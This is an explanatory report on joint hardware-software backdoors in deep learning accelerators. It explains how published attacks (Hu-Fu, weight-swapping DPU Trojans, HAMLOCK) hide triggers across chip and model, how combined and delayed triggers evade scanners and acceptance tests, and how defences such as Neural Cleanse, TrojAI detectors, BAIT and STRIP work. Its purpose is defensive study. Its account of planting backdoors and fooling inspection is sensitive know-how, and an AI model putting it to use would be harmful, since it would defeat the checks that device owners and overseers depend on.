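# Detecting and defending against joint hardware-software attacks on deep learning inference

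## What a joint hardware-software attack is

A joint hardware-software attack on deep learning inference is sabotage that splits a hidden fault between a chip and the neural network or input data it processes. Inference means running a trained neural network on new inputs to get predictions. Cars, cameras and other devices often do this on an accelerator, which is a chip, or part of one, that runs neural-network arithmetic quickly and with little power. The attacker alters the accelerator's circuit and also adds a pattern to the input, edits a few numbers in the network, or both. The hardware and software changes can each pass inspection alone, and the network gives the attacker's chosen answer only when they are combined.

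Neither machine-learning security nor hardware security fully covers such attacks. Machine-learning security specialists study models and usually assume that the chip computes correctly, while those in hardware security study circuits and have less reason to ask what a network has learned.

### From camera to prediction

A traffic-sign reader shows how the parts fit together in normal use. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023), in *Evil from Within*, worked with one that ran on the Xilinx DPU, a commercial accelerator design. They loaded it onto an FPGA, a chip whose circuit the user configures after manufacture. (The alternative is an ASIC, whose circuit the factory fixes for good.)

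Suppose the camera photographs a stop sign. Software on an ordinary processor scales the picture to 200 by 200 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 120,000 numbers. These pass through the network layer by layer. A layer consists of neurons, and the number that a neuron outputs is its activation. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the calculation for layer *i* as

*a*ᵢ = φ(*w*ᵢ *a*ᵢ₋₁ + *b*ᵢ)

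Here *a*ᵢ₋₁ stands for the activations of the previous layer (for the first layer, the picture itself), *w*ᵢ for the weights that multiply them, *b*ᵢ for constants called biases, and φ for a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed. The last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each class of sign, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit.

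The accelerator has too little memory to hold the whole network, so the processor runs the network one layer at a time. For each layer, a load engine copies weights and inputs from shared memory into a buffer on the chip, a compute engine multiplies and adds, and a store engine writes the results back. Software outside the chip therefore has a record of what enters and leaves it, but not of the arithmetic in between. A circuit that swapped one weight for another inside the buffer would leave the model file unchanged.

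The trained model must also be quantised, or converted to numbers with fewer bits, before it runs on the chip. Training normally uses 32-bit numbers, while the DPU uses 8-bit numbers, which can take only 256 values. Quantisation divides the range between the smallest and largest weights into 255 equal steps and rounds each weight to the nearest of the 256 resulting values. If the weights run from −1 to 1, each step is about 0.008. This rounding alone cut the sign reader's accuracy from 97.43% to 94.49%. Warnecke and colleagues' sabotaged versions also stayed at about 94%, so an engineer who finds the chip a few percentage points less accurate than the original model could attribute the drop to quantisation rather than sabotage.

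### Backdoors in models and Trojans in circuits

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in which a network gives an answer chosen by an attacker when a chosen condition is met. In an ordinary backdoor, the condition is an input trigger, such as a small patch in an image, and the weights contain the whole mechanism. Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who pays someone else to train a network, tests it on held-out images, and accepts it if its accuracy reaches a target. A dishonest trainer has to meet that target while still changing the network's answers on triggered images.

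An attacker can plant a backdoor in a network by adding copies of training images with a trigger and a false label. In one experiment, a detector for US traffic signs trained this way mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs in 90% to 94% of cases when the sign carried a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. The detector also classified a real stop sign near the researchers' office, with a real Post-it on it, as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

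Inside the network, groups of neurons became active only when the trigger was present. Model-only attacks are vulnerable to detection because a triggered image produces the wrong answer on any chip, and anyone with the model file can search it for the mechanism.

Machine-learning researchers often also call these backdoors Trojans. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) sorts them into five classes by whether they enter through data, model, software library, individual neurons or hardware. A hardware Trojan in the stricter sense is a malicious change to a circuit. It usually consists of a trigger circuit, which detects the condition for acting, and a payload circuit, which changes the computation. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) notes that a Trojan that rarely acts can pass the normal tests after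 fabrication.

In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) built a hardware-only example. They altered FINN, an open-source compiler that turns a trained network into an FPGA accelerator, so that it added a Trojan to the last layer. The Trojan's trigger circuit counts inferences, and its payload circuit changes the logits. From the fifth inference on, the most damaging version raised one class's logit above all the others. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, fell from 84.19% to 10.00%, the same as random guessing. A version that acted only on every fifth image reduced accuracy to 69.80%. Neither version changed the model or its weights. FINN's check missed the Trojan because it runs a single input and resets the circuit each time, so the counter never reaches five.

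A counter does not depend on what the image shows, however, so the fifth image gets the wrong answer whether it shows a stop sign or a tree. Li, Yu and colleagues (2018) argued in *Hu-Fu* that a hardware Trojan alone is too imprecise for many purposes, because it can swap two logits or crash the system but cannot make a face recogniser mistake a particular stranger for an authorised employee.

Researchers have proposed circuits that look for particular content. In *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, Clements and Lao (2018) proposed one of the earliest Trojans for neural networks, which changes no weights. According to Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025), in *HAMLOCK*, this Trojan recognises one specific input by comparing a small share of the network's activations with a stored pattern. They object that the same sticker on different pictures produces different patterns, and that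 a circuit able to match them all would be large enough to notice.

### The joint attack and its strictest form

A joint attack needs both an altered chip and a software-side element, which can be an input trigger, edited weights, or both. Combining them is useful because a neural network is good at recognizing a sticker in varied scenes, while a circuit can change a result without altering the model file. The published designs divide the work differently. Li and colleagues pair edited weights with a switch in the circuit. In Warnecke and colleagues' design, the chip replaces a few weights so that the model responds to a sticker. Amgain and colleagues edit a few neurons whose activations set off a circuit that changes the logits.

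The strictest form has an exact definition. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, write *F*_θ(*x*; *h*) for the class that a model with parameters θ predicts for input *x* on hardware *h*. Let *x*′ be an input with the trigger, *y* its true class and *y*ₜ the attacker's class, different from *y*. The attack then aims at

*F*_θ(*x*′; trusted chip) = *y*  and  *F*_θ(*x*′; altered chip) = *y*ₜ

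while inputs without the trigger get the same answer on both chips. The model θ is the same on both sides, including any edits the attacker has made to it. Amgain and colleagues' printed formula asks for less, since its first half refers to the clean model before editing. Their text and their measurements support the stronger condition: at most 0.6% of triggered images got the attacker's class when the edited model ran without the altered hardware, and 93% to 100% did with it.

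For a stop sign and a sticker that should turn it into a speed-limit sign, the three kinds of attack give these predictions:

| Attack | Plain sign, trusted chip | Sign with sticker, trusted chip | Plain sign, delivered chip | Sign with sticker, delivered chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | stop | speed limit | stop | speed limit |
| Hardware only, with a counter | stop | stop | wrong when the counter fires | wrong when the counter fires |
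| Joint, strictest form | stop | stop | stop | speed limit |

The joint attack causes no fault in the first two columns, which cover scanning the model on a trusted computer, or in the third, which covers testing the delivered chip with ordinary pictures. A tester would see the fault only by using the delivered chip with the right sticker, which the attacker keeps secret. Li and colleagues' design meets a looser condition, because its input is an ordinary photograph and the switch in the circuit replaces the sticker.

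### Where an attacker can get in

The chip and the model usually reach a product by separate routes, so a joint attacker needs access to both or to a place where they come together, such as the hardware vendor. Amgain and colleagues describe two cases. In one, a customer downloads an already edited model from a public repository and sends it to a dishonest vendor for deployment. In the other, the customer trains a clean model, and the vendor edits it before putting it on the chip. Nobody scans the model in the second case, because the customer trusts a model they trained themselves.

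The attack described by Warnecke and colleagues has two stages. First, someone adds a dormant circuit to the accelerator before or during manufacture, when the model may not exist yet. Later, someone with access to a device in use extracts the model, computes the substitute weights and loads them into the circuit. Different people can carry out the two stages, and neither needs to know the details of the other's work.

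| Stage | What an attacker there can change | Who can inspect what |
|---|---|---|
| Design house | The circuit description of the accelerator | The design house's own engineers can read everything; a buyer of the chip has no independent design to compare it with |
| Third-party circuit block | A ready-made block that goes into a larger chip | The firm that assembles the chip can read the block if the vendor allows it; the DPU's files are public but encrypted |
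| Compiler toolchain | The circuit code, or the placement of weights in the chip's memory | The user can examine the model that goes in and simulate the design that comes out |
| Foundry | The layout, just before fabrication | The designer can test finished chips against the original design, or image them layer by layer at great cost |
| Model repository | The weights of a model on offer | The repository and the customer both have the complete file |
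| Field update | Substitute weights; on an FPGA, the circuit too | The owner can check that the model file is unaltered, but usually cannot read an encrypted FPGA configuration |

Having the complete model file gives a buyer only limited help in finding hidden behaviour. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoored models, describes changes to a network's architecture as fairly easy to find, since most networks follow well-known published designs and a buyer can ask the reason for any departure. Hidden behaviour in the values of the weights is much harder to find. Once the model is on the chip, Amgain and colleagues consider it practically impossible for a buyer to read back and verify the weights. The buyer can then only feed in inputs and look at the outputs.

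On the hardware side, whether the designer has a trusted reference, meaning a chip, design or copy of the model known to be unaltered, depends on who the attacker is. If the foundry is dishonest, the designer still has one. If the designer or a block supplier is dishonest, no clean design of the chip may exist anywhere, and Warnecke and colleagues add that formal verification would then fall to the party that inserted the Trojan. Even an honest designer can test too early to catch an attack. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) describes a foundry or block vendor that tampers with the multiply-and-add unit so that it wears out early and starts producing errors after the designer's final tests.

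### Which chips the threat covers

Most of this research concerns custom accelerators for edge devices, which process data locally instead of sending it to a data centre. Amgain and colleagues exclude GPUs and ordinary processors because these chips are designed for high throughput in desktops and data centres and do not suit the tight energy and timing limits of small devices. Their other reason is that custom chips often depend on outside firms for design and fabrication.

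There is also a technical reason, though it is a matter of degree. In an accelerator made for a single model, each neuron has a fixed place in the circuit, so an attacker can put a Trojan exactly there. On a chip that runs many models, the attacker Amgain and colleagues describe must also control the compiler, so that it sends the chosen neurons to the altered units. They expect this to take little effort for a vendor that supplies both the chip and the compiler.

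Other work includes a wider range of chips. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists GPUs and TPUs (Google's accelerators) among the possible targets of hardware Trojans. Warnecke and colleagues argue that their FPGA attack would also work on ASICs, and they name the TPU because its architecture resembles the DPU's. That seems right for the circuit, and it weakens any sharp division between edge and data-centre chips. The case for GPUs rests on analogy so far, because the three joint attacks above all target FPGA or ASIC accelerators.

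Möller and colleagues' own attack runs on unaltered GPUs. Computers round the result of each floating-point addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum slightly. One calculation whose exact answer is 1 gave 0.99999994 on an Nvidia A100 and 0.99999905 on an H100. Möller and colleagues edited a model so that a chosen image lay almost exactly on the border between two classes, which made two GPUs give different predictions for it. The success rate was above 90% for nearly every pair of GPUs they tried. The attack worked only for a handful of images picked in advance, and it mostly failed with more than four per model.

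This matters for anyone who hopes to detect a joint attack by comparing two devices, although it is not a joint attack itself because it needs no altered chip. On GPUs, the two outputs may differ because of rounding alone. Accelerators that compute with integers, as many quantised ones do, are easier to compare because integers that stay within range add up to the same total in any order.

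## How the published attacks divide the work between model and chip

A joint attack must detect when to act and then produce the wrong answer. The published designs divide these two tasks between the model and the chip in different ways, so they leave different traces.

### Early attacks that used only the circuit

In the first hardware Trojans for neural networks, the circuit both detected the trigger and altered the computation. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* assumes an attacker who knows the network's structure and weights but has no training or test images. The attacker picks one image and works out which activations it produces in a chosen layer. When those activations occur, the Trojan alters the output of a few neurons, which changes the prediction. On a classifier of handwritten digits, altering an average of 0.03% of the neurons in the fifth layer, or about two out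 of 5,880, made the network misread the chosen image. Making the network read it as a particular wrong digit took 0.39%, or about 23 neurons. No prediction on the test images changed, so a tester would need the attacker's image to see the fault. The attack would also be hard to trigger in a finished product, because its camera is unlikely to take exactly that picture.

Unusual activations, rather than one particular image, can also trigger a Trojan. In *A Stealthy Hardware Trojan Exploiting the Architectural Vulnerability of Deep Learning Architectures*, Odetola, Mohammed and Hasan (2019) ran 100 validation images through a network and recorded the values in one layer. Their Trojan acts when a value falls between three and four standard deviations from the average. It then replaces the next image with one stored on the chip and resets itself. The attack doesn't change the weights, and the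 design with the Trojan used up to about 2% more of the FPGA's logic.

The Trojan acted on 20 of 1,000 images, so the attacker can expect it to act eventually but cannot choose which image it replaces. If each image has a 2% chance of activating it, a test with 100 ordinary images has an 87% chance of activating it at least once. As a further precaution, Odetola and colleagues suggest that the model's owner could give the hardware designer validation images with randomly rescaled pixels, so that the designer would calculate the wrong range of rare values.

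### A switch that turns off part of the network

In Hu-Fu, their 2018 attack, Li and colleagues moved most of the work into the model. Their attacker supplies both the accelerator and the software that prepares models for it, but cannot alter the inputs. The weights fall into two sets, *A* and *B*. Normally the chip uses both. When the trigger circuit acts, the payload circuit replaces everything that *B* contributes with zero, which leaves *A* to make the prediction alone. For a picture *x* that the attacker wants misclassified, with true class *y* and attacker's class *y*ₜ, the aim is

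*F*_{A and B}(*x*) = *y*  and  *F*_A(*x*) = *y*ₜ

The attacker trains *A* to give the wrong answers and *B* to correct them.

Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, a small image classifier, by trying to make it confuse airplanes with cars. In their first design, *A* contains five of the nine weights in each small filter that the network slides over the image. With the switch on, the network classified 95.2% of airplanes as cars and 90.1% of cars as airplanes, an average success rate of 92.6%. With the switch off, its accuracy was 91.78%, compared with 91.79% for an unaltered network. The second design suits chips that process several input channels in parallel, and *A* contains two of every eight channels. Its success rate was 70.4%, and its accuracy with the switch off was 91.61%. Li and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to whole filters being harder to remove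 than single weights.

They also carried out the face-recognition attack that they consider impossible with a hardware Trojan alone. They left one person out of the normal training data and trained *A* to identify that person as someone else. With the switch on, the first design misidentified the person in 78.9% of cases and the second in 70%. With the switch off, the same mistake still occurred in 12.2% and 44.4% of cases, respectively. The paper's 100% success rate for faces comes from an easier test, which swapped two people whom the network had been trained to recognize.

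These errors with the switch off could reveal the attack. If a stranger gets through a door in 44.4% of attempts, an ordinary test with strangers' faces might detect the problem, provided the test includes that stranger. In the first design, the wrong answers had a confidence of 0.49 with the switch off, compared with 0.92 with it on, so a system that accepts only confident matches would hide many of these errors.

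#### Does Hu-Fu need a wire?

The simplest Hu-Fu trigger that Li and colleagues describe is a one-bit wire connected to a pin, but they also list triggers based on combinations of signals, sequences of events, voltage and sensor readings. Amgain and colleagues object that Hu-Fu is largely unworkable against remote devices because its switch is often a physical wire, so the attacker must have access to the device while it is running. This objection applies only to the simplest version, since a circuit that counts events does not need anyone near the device.

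Li and colleagues' experiments answer only part of the objection, because they measure what the network does once the switch is on and do not test a way of turning it on remotely. How much this matters depends on the attack. Swapping airplanes and cars requires good timing, since leaving the switch on would ruin the results for two of the ten classes. Timing matters less for the face attack, because the recogniser's accuracy was still 99.17% with the switch on, compared with 99.37% with it off. An attacker could use a simple timer and leave the switch on for weeks, because the weights recognise the right person.

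Li and colleagues' figures suggest that Hu-Fu adds little hardware. Amgain and colleagues also argue that it adds hardware because it reserves a large part of the network for the attack, but the network stays the same size, and the reserved weights are still used for normal inference when the switch is off. In a simple simulation, the payload circuit needed almost no extra logic on an FPGA because it could reuse a reset signal that the arithmetic units already had. A well-hidden trigger circuit would need more logic.

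#### What an inspector could find

For the attacker, Hu-Fu's main weakness is that the model contains the whole fault. An inspector who guessed which weights belong to *A* could set the others to zero and reproduce the wrong answers on a trusted computer. There may be few plausible guesses, since the division follows the way the accelerator groups its calculations. The result would also look strange, because a network that loses many of its weights without retraining normally becomes less accurate on all classes, whereas this one would still recognise eight classes well and mistake the other two for each other.

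The chip gives the same scores as the model until the switch comes on, so comparing them before then would show no difference. Once the switch is on, the chip's scores would change for almost every picture, even where the predicted class stayed the same. A monitor that compared the chip's scores with the model's during use could therefore detect the switch, even if the defender didn't know which pictures the attacker was targeting. Li and colleagues left detection to future work.

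### Weights swapped inside the chip

In the attack by Warnecke and colleagues, the model file stays untouched and the chip contains all the changes. Write θ for the weights in the file and δ for the attacker's changes, which are zero for all but a few weights. The owner runs θ, and the chip calculates with θ + δ. The attacker chooses δ so that, for a stop sign *x* and the same sign with a sticker *x*′,

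*F*_{θ+δ}(*x*) = stop  and  *F*_{θ+δ}(*x*′) = right of way

The Trojan is in the accelerator's load engine, where it replaces the original weights with the substitutes on their way into the buffer. It uses the data's memory address to time the swap, and it acts only on the target model. Rowhammer attacks, which flip bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells, also change weights, but much less reliably.

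#### How small the change can be

The chip has room for only a few substitute weights, and using fewer changes requires a larger sticker. To reach a 90% success rate in software, Warnecke and colleagues needed 617 changed weights with a sticker covering 1% of the image, but only seven with one covering 6.25%. A larger sticker can activate a neuron more strongly, but people are more likely to notice it on a real street sign. A large network gives little protection. In a face recogniser with more than 10 million weights in its last layer, five changes were enough with a sticker covering 7% of the image, and accuracy fell by 0.8 points.

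Quantisation limits the attacker as well. The largest and smallest weights set the size of the rounding steps, so one extreme new value changes how all the others are rounded. In one case, a backdoor that changed only two weights required 43,739 changes after quantisation, far too many for a Trojan to store. Making several moderate changes instead worked better.

Warnecke and colleagues then ran the attack on a real FPGA board. After quantisation, seven changes were no longer enough for a 90% success rate. They settled on 30, which gave a success rate of 78.15% and made the circuit 0.24% larger. The success rate levelled off at about 83% from 40 changes onward. The attack did not slow inference.

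Their paper gives the 30 weights as 0.069% of the model's parameters, but that percentage fits the last layer, which has about 44,000 weights. The whole network has millions, so the share of the model that changes is even smaller.

The 0.24% also excludes the space an ASIC would need for a separate, hidden way to receive the substitute weights. In the demonstration, the researchers loaded them by updating the FPGA's configuration.

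#### What an inspector could find

The model file is genuine, so its checksum will match and a scan will find nothing. Testing accuracy on ordinary signs will not expose the Trojan either, because the Trojan hardly changes it. Warnecke and colleagues suggest comparing many of the chip's outputs with those of the quantised model in software, but warn that this may show a discrepancy without revealing the sticker or the backdoor behind it.

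The comparison is more promising if the inspector can read the logits as well as the predicted class. Once loaded, the Trojan swaps the weights every time the model runs, whether or not the picture has a sticker. All the changes are in the last layer, so the logit *z*ₜ of the attacker's class shifts by

Δ*z*ₜ = Σⱼ δⱼ*a*ⱼ

where *a*ⱼ is the activation that the changed weight δⱼ multiplies. This is zero only if the neurons involved are silent or their effects cancel out, and rounding can hide a very small shift. On a plain stop sign, the shift is too small to change the prediction, but a comparison of exact scores could still pick it up. If the system reports only "stop", this trace is lost.

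A new chip will produce correct scores in an acceptance test, because the attacker loads the substitute weights only later, perhaps during a routine inspection of the car or through a remote update. On an FPGA, an owner who had kept a checksum of the approved configuration could detect a change to it, even without being able to read the configuration.

A routine update of the model would not reliably remove the threat. Warnecke and colleagues fine-tuned three models on new data for 20 epochs, and the backdoor kept a high success rate. The Trojan they built responds only to the original model, but they note that an attacker could make it also accept slightly different weights.

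### Neurons that signal to the circuit

Amgain and colleagues, who presented HAMLOCK at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, use the model to recognise the sticker and the chip to produce the wrong answer. The attacker edits up to three neurons so that their activations become unusually high when the sticker is in the picture. A trigger circuit checks those activations. If *a*ₖ is the activation of watched neuron *k* and τₖ its threshold, the circuit acts when

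*a*ₖ(*x*) > τₖ for every watched neuron *k*

The payload circuit then raises the logit of the attacker's class above all the others.

The circuit can be tiny because it does not need the exact activations. A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for its sign, eight for its exponent, which gives its approximate size, and 23 for its digits. HAMLOCK's circuit reads only the sign or the exponent, and it added at most 0.1% to the area. The DPU, the accelerator in the traffic-sign example, uses 8-bit integers, which have no exponent, so the circuit would need a different comparison there.

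The attacker has to edit the model specially, so its weights must differ from the original's. Amgain and colleagues tried attaching the circuit to a model with an ordinary backdoor, trained on poisoned images as in Gu and colleagues' attack, but found no single neuron that clearly separated pictures with the sticker from those without it.

The attacker needs full access to the model and a small set of ordinary images to do this. Amgain and colleagues used 100 images and argue that a hardware vendor would plausibly receive such a set to check the chip's performance. In one test, five images were enough for a 70% success rate.

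The attack was tested on four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (German traffic signs), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). The sticker was a three-by-three-pixel square.

| Dataset | Largest loss of accuracy on ordinary images | Success without the altered chip | Success with the altered chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 points (98.9% to 98.5%) | 0.1% | 100% |
| GTSRB | 1.0 points (94.7% to 93.7%) | 0% to 0.2% | 96.8% to 100% |
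| CIFAR-10 | 1.8 points (92.9% to 91.1%) | 0.5% to 0.6% | 93.6% to 100% |
| ImageNet | 2.8 points (71.6% to 68.8%) | 0.1% | 93.0% to 100% |

The losses here come from the paper's results table. The paper's text gives slightly lower maximums for three of the datasets, including 2.6 points for ImageNet.

The version with one edited neuron succeeded every time. That neuron is in the first layer, so it receives the sticker's pixels directly. Because a defender might check the first layer neuron by neuron, Amgain and colleagues added a three-neuron version that spreads the signal over three randomly chosen layers. It is somewhat less reliable. Using more neurons makes it more reliable but lowers the model's accuracy. In one test, going from one neuron to nine raised the success rate from 74% to 97.7% and lowered accuracy from 92.3% to 89.3%.

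The hardware evidence is weaker than for the attack on the DPU. Amgain and colleagues estimated area and power by synthesis, in which software translates a circuit description into gates, without manufacturing a chip. They acknowledge that such attacks on deep learning accelerators have not been widely observed outside the laboratory.

#### What an inspector could find

The edited model's predictions alone reveal little about the attack, and the backdoor scanners that Amgain and colleagues tried did not detect it. Comparing the chip's scores with those of the same edited model in software would also show no difference on ordinary pictures, because HAMLOCK's circuit changes the scores only when all the watched neurons exceed their thresholds. This comparison is more likely to expose the weight-swapping Trojan, which changes the scores of ordinary pictures too.

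A customer who trained the model, however, has the clean original and could run it on a trusted computer alongside the chip. A 2.8-point loss in accuracy means that the two versions must disagree on at least 28 of every 1,000 test images on average, even with no sticker present. The customer would have to quantise the original in the same way as the chip's version, or rounding could explain some of the differences. The test is weaker on simple tasks such as MNIST, where the accuracy loss guarantees only four disagreements per 1,000 images, and some versions of the attack caused hardly any loss.

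A customer who downloaded the edited model has no clean original to compare it with, so the best available comparison is the published accuracy of similar networks. A gap of one or two percentage points would hardly raise suspicion.

### Combined, sequential and delayed triggers

A circuit can add its own conditions to the one the model recognises. Amgain and colleagues tested two ways of combining stickers, one in the bottom left corner of the image and one in the bottom right. In the first, the circuit acted only if both were present, and the attack's success rate rose from 0% with either sticker alone to 100% with both. In the second, either sticker was enough, and the success rate was again 100%. Both versions needed very little extra hardware.

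Requiring two stickers makes the trigger much harder to find. Suppose a tester has 1,000 candidate stickers, including the right ones. Trying them one at a time takes 1,000 tests per picture and finds nothing, while trying every pair takes 499,500. The second condition could instead be part of the scene, such as fog around a particular road sign, which a tester would have even less reason to try.

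Amgain and colleagues also describe two types of trigger they did not test. A sequential trigger activates after several patterns appear in a certain order, which would double the number of pairs in the example to 999,000. A delayed trigger activates only after a certain time has passed or the chip has made a certain number of predictions. A tester who used the right sticker too early would still see the correct answer. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* gives the example of a car whose backdoor stays dormant until a certain mileage, so the failure looks like wear.

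Ahmed and colleagues demonstrated the delay on a real FPGA board, using a counter-based Trojan with no software component. Combining such a counter with HAMLOCK's trigger circuit seems straightforward, although the evidence for the two parts comes from separate experiments.

As Help Net Security points out, the HAMLOCK paper calls for defences that cover both the model and the chip but does not provide one. Its most concrete suggestion is that chip-design tools could look for anomalies by comparing a compiled model's path through the circuit with the hardware layout. HAMLOCK co-author Swarup Bhunia told the outlet that an effective defence is possible.

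### Traces of each attack

The table assumes that the inspector does not know the sticker or the moment at which a switch will come on.

| | Li and colleagues (Hu-Fu) | Warnecke and colleagues | Amgain and colleagues (HAMLOCK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the model | Weights throughout the network | None outside the chip | Weights of up to three neurons |
| Change in the chip | A switch that turns off part of the network | A Trojan that swaps about 30 weights | A circuit that checks up to three activations and raises one logit |
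| What activates the wrong answer | The switch, with an ordinary picture | A sticker, once someone has loaded the substitute weights | A sticker, possibly with further conditions |
| Trace in the model file | Part of the network gives the wrong answers when run alone | None | Edited weights, visible by comparison with a clean original |
| Trace in the chip's answers to ordinary pictures | None with the switch off; changed scores on almost every picture with it on | None before loading; small shifts in one class's logit afterwards | None compared with the edited model; some different predictions compared with a clean original |
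| Trace in the circuit | Almost no extra logic for the payload circuit; more for a hidden trigger circuit | 0.24% more circuit, plus a way to load weights on an ASIC | At most 0.1% more area |

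## Scanning the model and its inputs for backdoors

A buyer can look for a backdoor by scanning the model file before deployment or by checking each input while the model runs. Researchers designed both kinds of test for backdoors that lie entirely in the weights. Most tests look for signs that a trigger changes the model's prediction. In the strictest form of joint attack, these signs appear only when the model runs on the altered chip.

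### Searching for the smallest sticker

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), described the best-known model scanner. It needs the model file and some correctly labelled images. The idea is that a backdoor creates a shortcut. If a sticker turns every sign into a speed-limit sign, a small change is enough to move any image into that class, while moving every image into an ordinary class takes a much larger one. Let δₜ be the smallest change that moves images of all other classes into the attacker's class *t*, δᵢ the same for another class *i*, and |*T*| the size of the attacker's sticker. Then

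δₜ ≤ |*T*| ≪ δᵢ  for every class *i* other than *t*

To measure these sizes, the scanner builds the smallest sticker it can for each class in turn. A sticker consists of a pattern Δ, which contains the colours, and a mask *m*, which has a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Adding the sticker to a picture *x* gives

*x*′ = (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·Δ

The picture stays as it was where the mask is 0, and the pattern covers it where the mask is 1. For class *t*, the scanner looks for the *m* and Δ that minimise

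CE(*f*(*x*′), *t*) + λ‖*m*‖₁

averaged over the test pictures. Here *f*(*x*′) stands for the model's class probabilities. The first term, the cross-entropy, is large when the model gives class *t* a low probability. The second is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels the sticker covers, and λ sets how much this size counts. The scanner adjusts the sticker by gradient descent, the method that normally adjusts weights during training, and leaves the weights alone.

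*Poison-then-Hide* (2026), a paper on a backdoor that activates when a customer fine-tunes the model, gives the settings of a recent version. This version sets λ to 0.02 and adds a small penalty for ragged masks. It runs for up to 300 steps per class and stops early once the model's average confidence in the class reaches 99%.

The last step is to check whether one sticker is much smaller than the rest. *BELT* (2023) gives the formula in words, which amounts to

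anomaly index = |*s*_min − median(*s*)| / (1.4826 × MAD)

where *s* is the list of sticker sizes, and MAD is the median distance of those sizes from their own median. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation. Neural Cleanse flags a model whose index is above 2.

Suppose the stickers for ten classes cover 12, 82, 88, 90, 94, 98, 101, 103, 107 and 110 pixels. The median is 96 and the MAD is 7.5, so the class with the 12-pixel sticker has an index of 84 / (1.4826 × 7.5), or about 7.6, and is the suspect. If that class had needed 85 pixels instead, the largest index would be 1.3 and the model would pass.

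An index above 2 is weaker evidence of a backdoor than *BELT* suggests when it puts the probability above 95%. If the sticker sizes in a clean model follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them will lie more than two standard deviations below the median. A clean model with ten classes then has about a 21% chance of failing the test, and one with 43 classes, such as a classifier for the GTSRB traffic signs, has about a 63% chance. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) reports that the threshold of 2 sometimes led to very high false-positive rates.

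The search can also find the wrong trigger. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse reconstructed a "trigger" that made a CIFAR-10 model answer "airplane" because the pattern looked like an airplane.

### Learning from many networks

To use MNTD, a scanner from 2021, the defender trains many networks for the same task, some clean and some with various backdoors, and then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. Amgain and colleagues describe MNTD as looking for statistical anomalies in the weights. The original version uses the networks' outputs on a set of chosen inputs, so it can also examine a model whose weights are unavailable. In both cases, the classifier learns only from the kinds of backdoor the defender thought to include.

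Other scanners analyze the weights directly, without running the model. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes them as fast and most accurate on smaller models, provided the defender has similar networks for reference. In large models, a backdoor's effect on the weights is too small to detect statistically.

### How well scanners find ordinary backdoors

The broadest evidence on these methods comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored networks.

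Sticker search, which the programme called trigger inversion, was arguably the most successful approach. The best detector of this kind reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.93 in the four image-classification rounds of 2020 and early 2021, and 0.86 in a round in September 2022. An AUC of 0.93 means that a randomly chosen backdoored network gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one 93% of the time, while guessing gives 0.5. The AUC reached 0.96 for object detection, but only 0.71 in a round on models that monitor network traffic.

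These figures are less reassuring for a public repository, where backdoors are presumably rare. In one TrojAI training set, 144 of 288 traffic-sign classifiers had a backdoor. Suppose instead that one model in 1,000 has one, and that a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. The detector would flag about 100 clean models for every backdoored one it caught.

Some false alarms come from what TrojAI calls natural Trojans. A clean model whose training images always showed cows on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and a scanner can flag this shortcut as a backdoor. The programme also found that detectors easily overfit to the round they were built for, and that moving one from images to text took a lot of extra work.

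Language models need a different search, because their inputs are words and the attacker's answer can be a whole sentence. BAIT, a scanner from a team at Purdue and the University of Massachusetts, looks for that sentence instead of the trigger. It tries each word fragment as the possible start of the sentence, adds it to ordinary prompts, and checks whether the model continues with the same text whatever the prompt. Its average AUC on 125 models was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods. Even so, the TrojAI report calls today's large language models an unsolved security problem. BAIT's tests used fixed sentences, mostly in models with around seven or eight billion parameters, whereas newer attacks can use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger.

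### Checking each input

Input detectors leave the question of the model open and ask whether a particular picture contains a trigger. STRIP, from 2019, mixes the picture with several ordinary ones and measures how uncertain the model's predictions become. If *p*ₙ,꜀ is the probability that the model gives to class *c* for the *n*th of *N* mixtures, the average uncertainty, or entropy, is

*H* = −(1/*N*) Σₙ Σ꜀ *p*ₙ,꜀ log₂ *p*ₙ,꜀

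With ten classes, *H* ranges from 0, when the model gives all the probability to one class every time, to 3.3, when it gives every class the same probability. A picture of a stop sign should produce varied and uncertain predictions when it is mixed with a picture of a tree or a truck. If the stop sign has a sticker that activates a backdoor, the model may predict "speed limit" with high confidence for every mixture. STRIP therefore flags pictures with an unusually low *H*.

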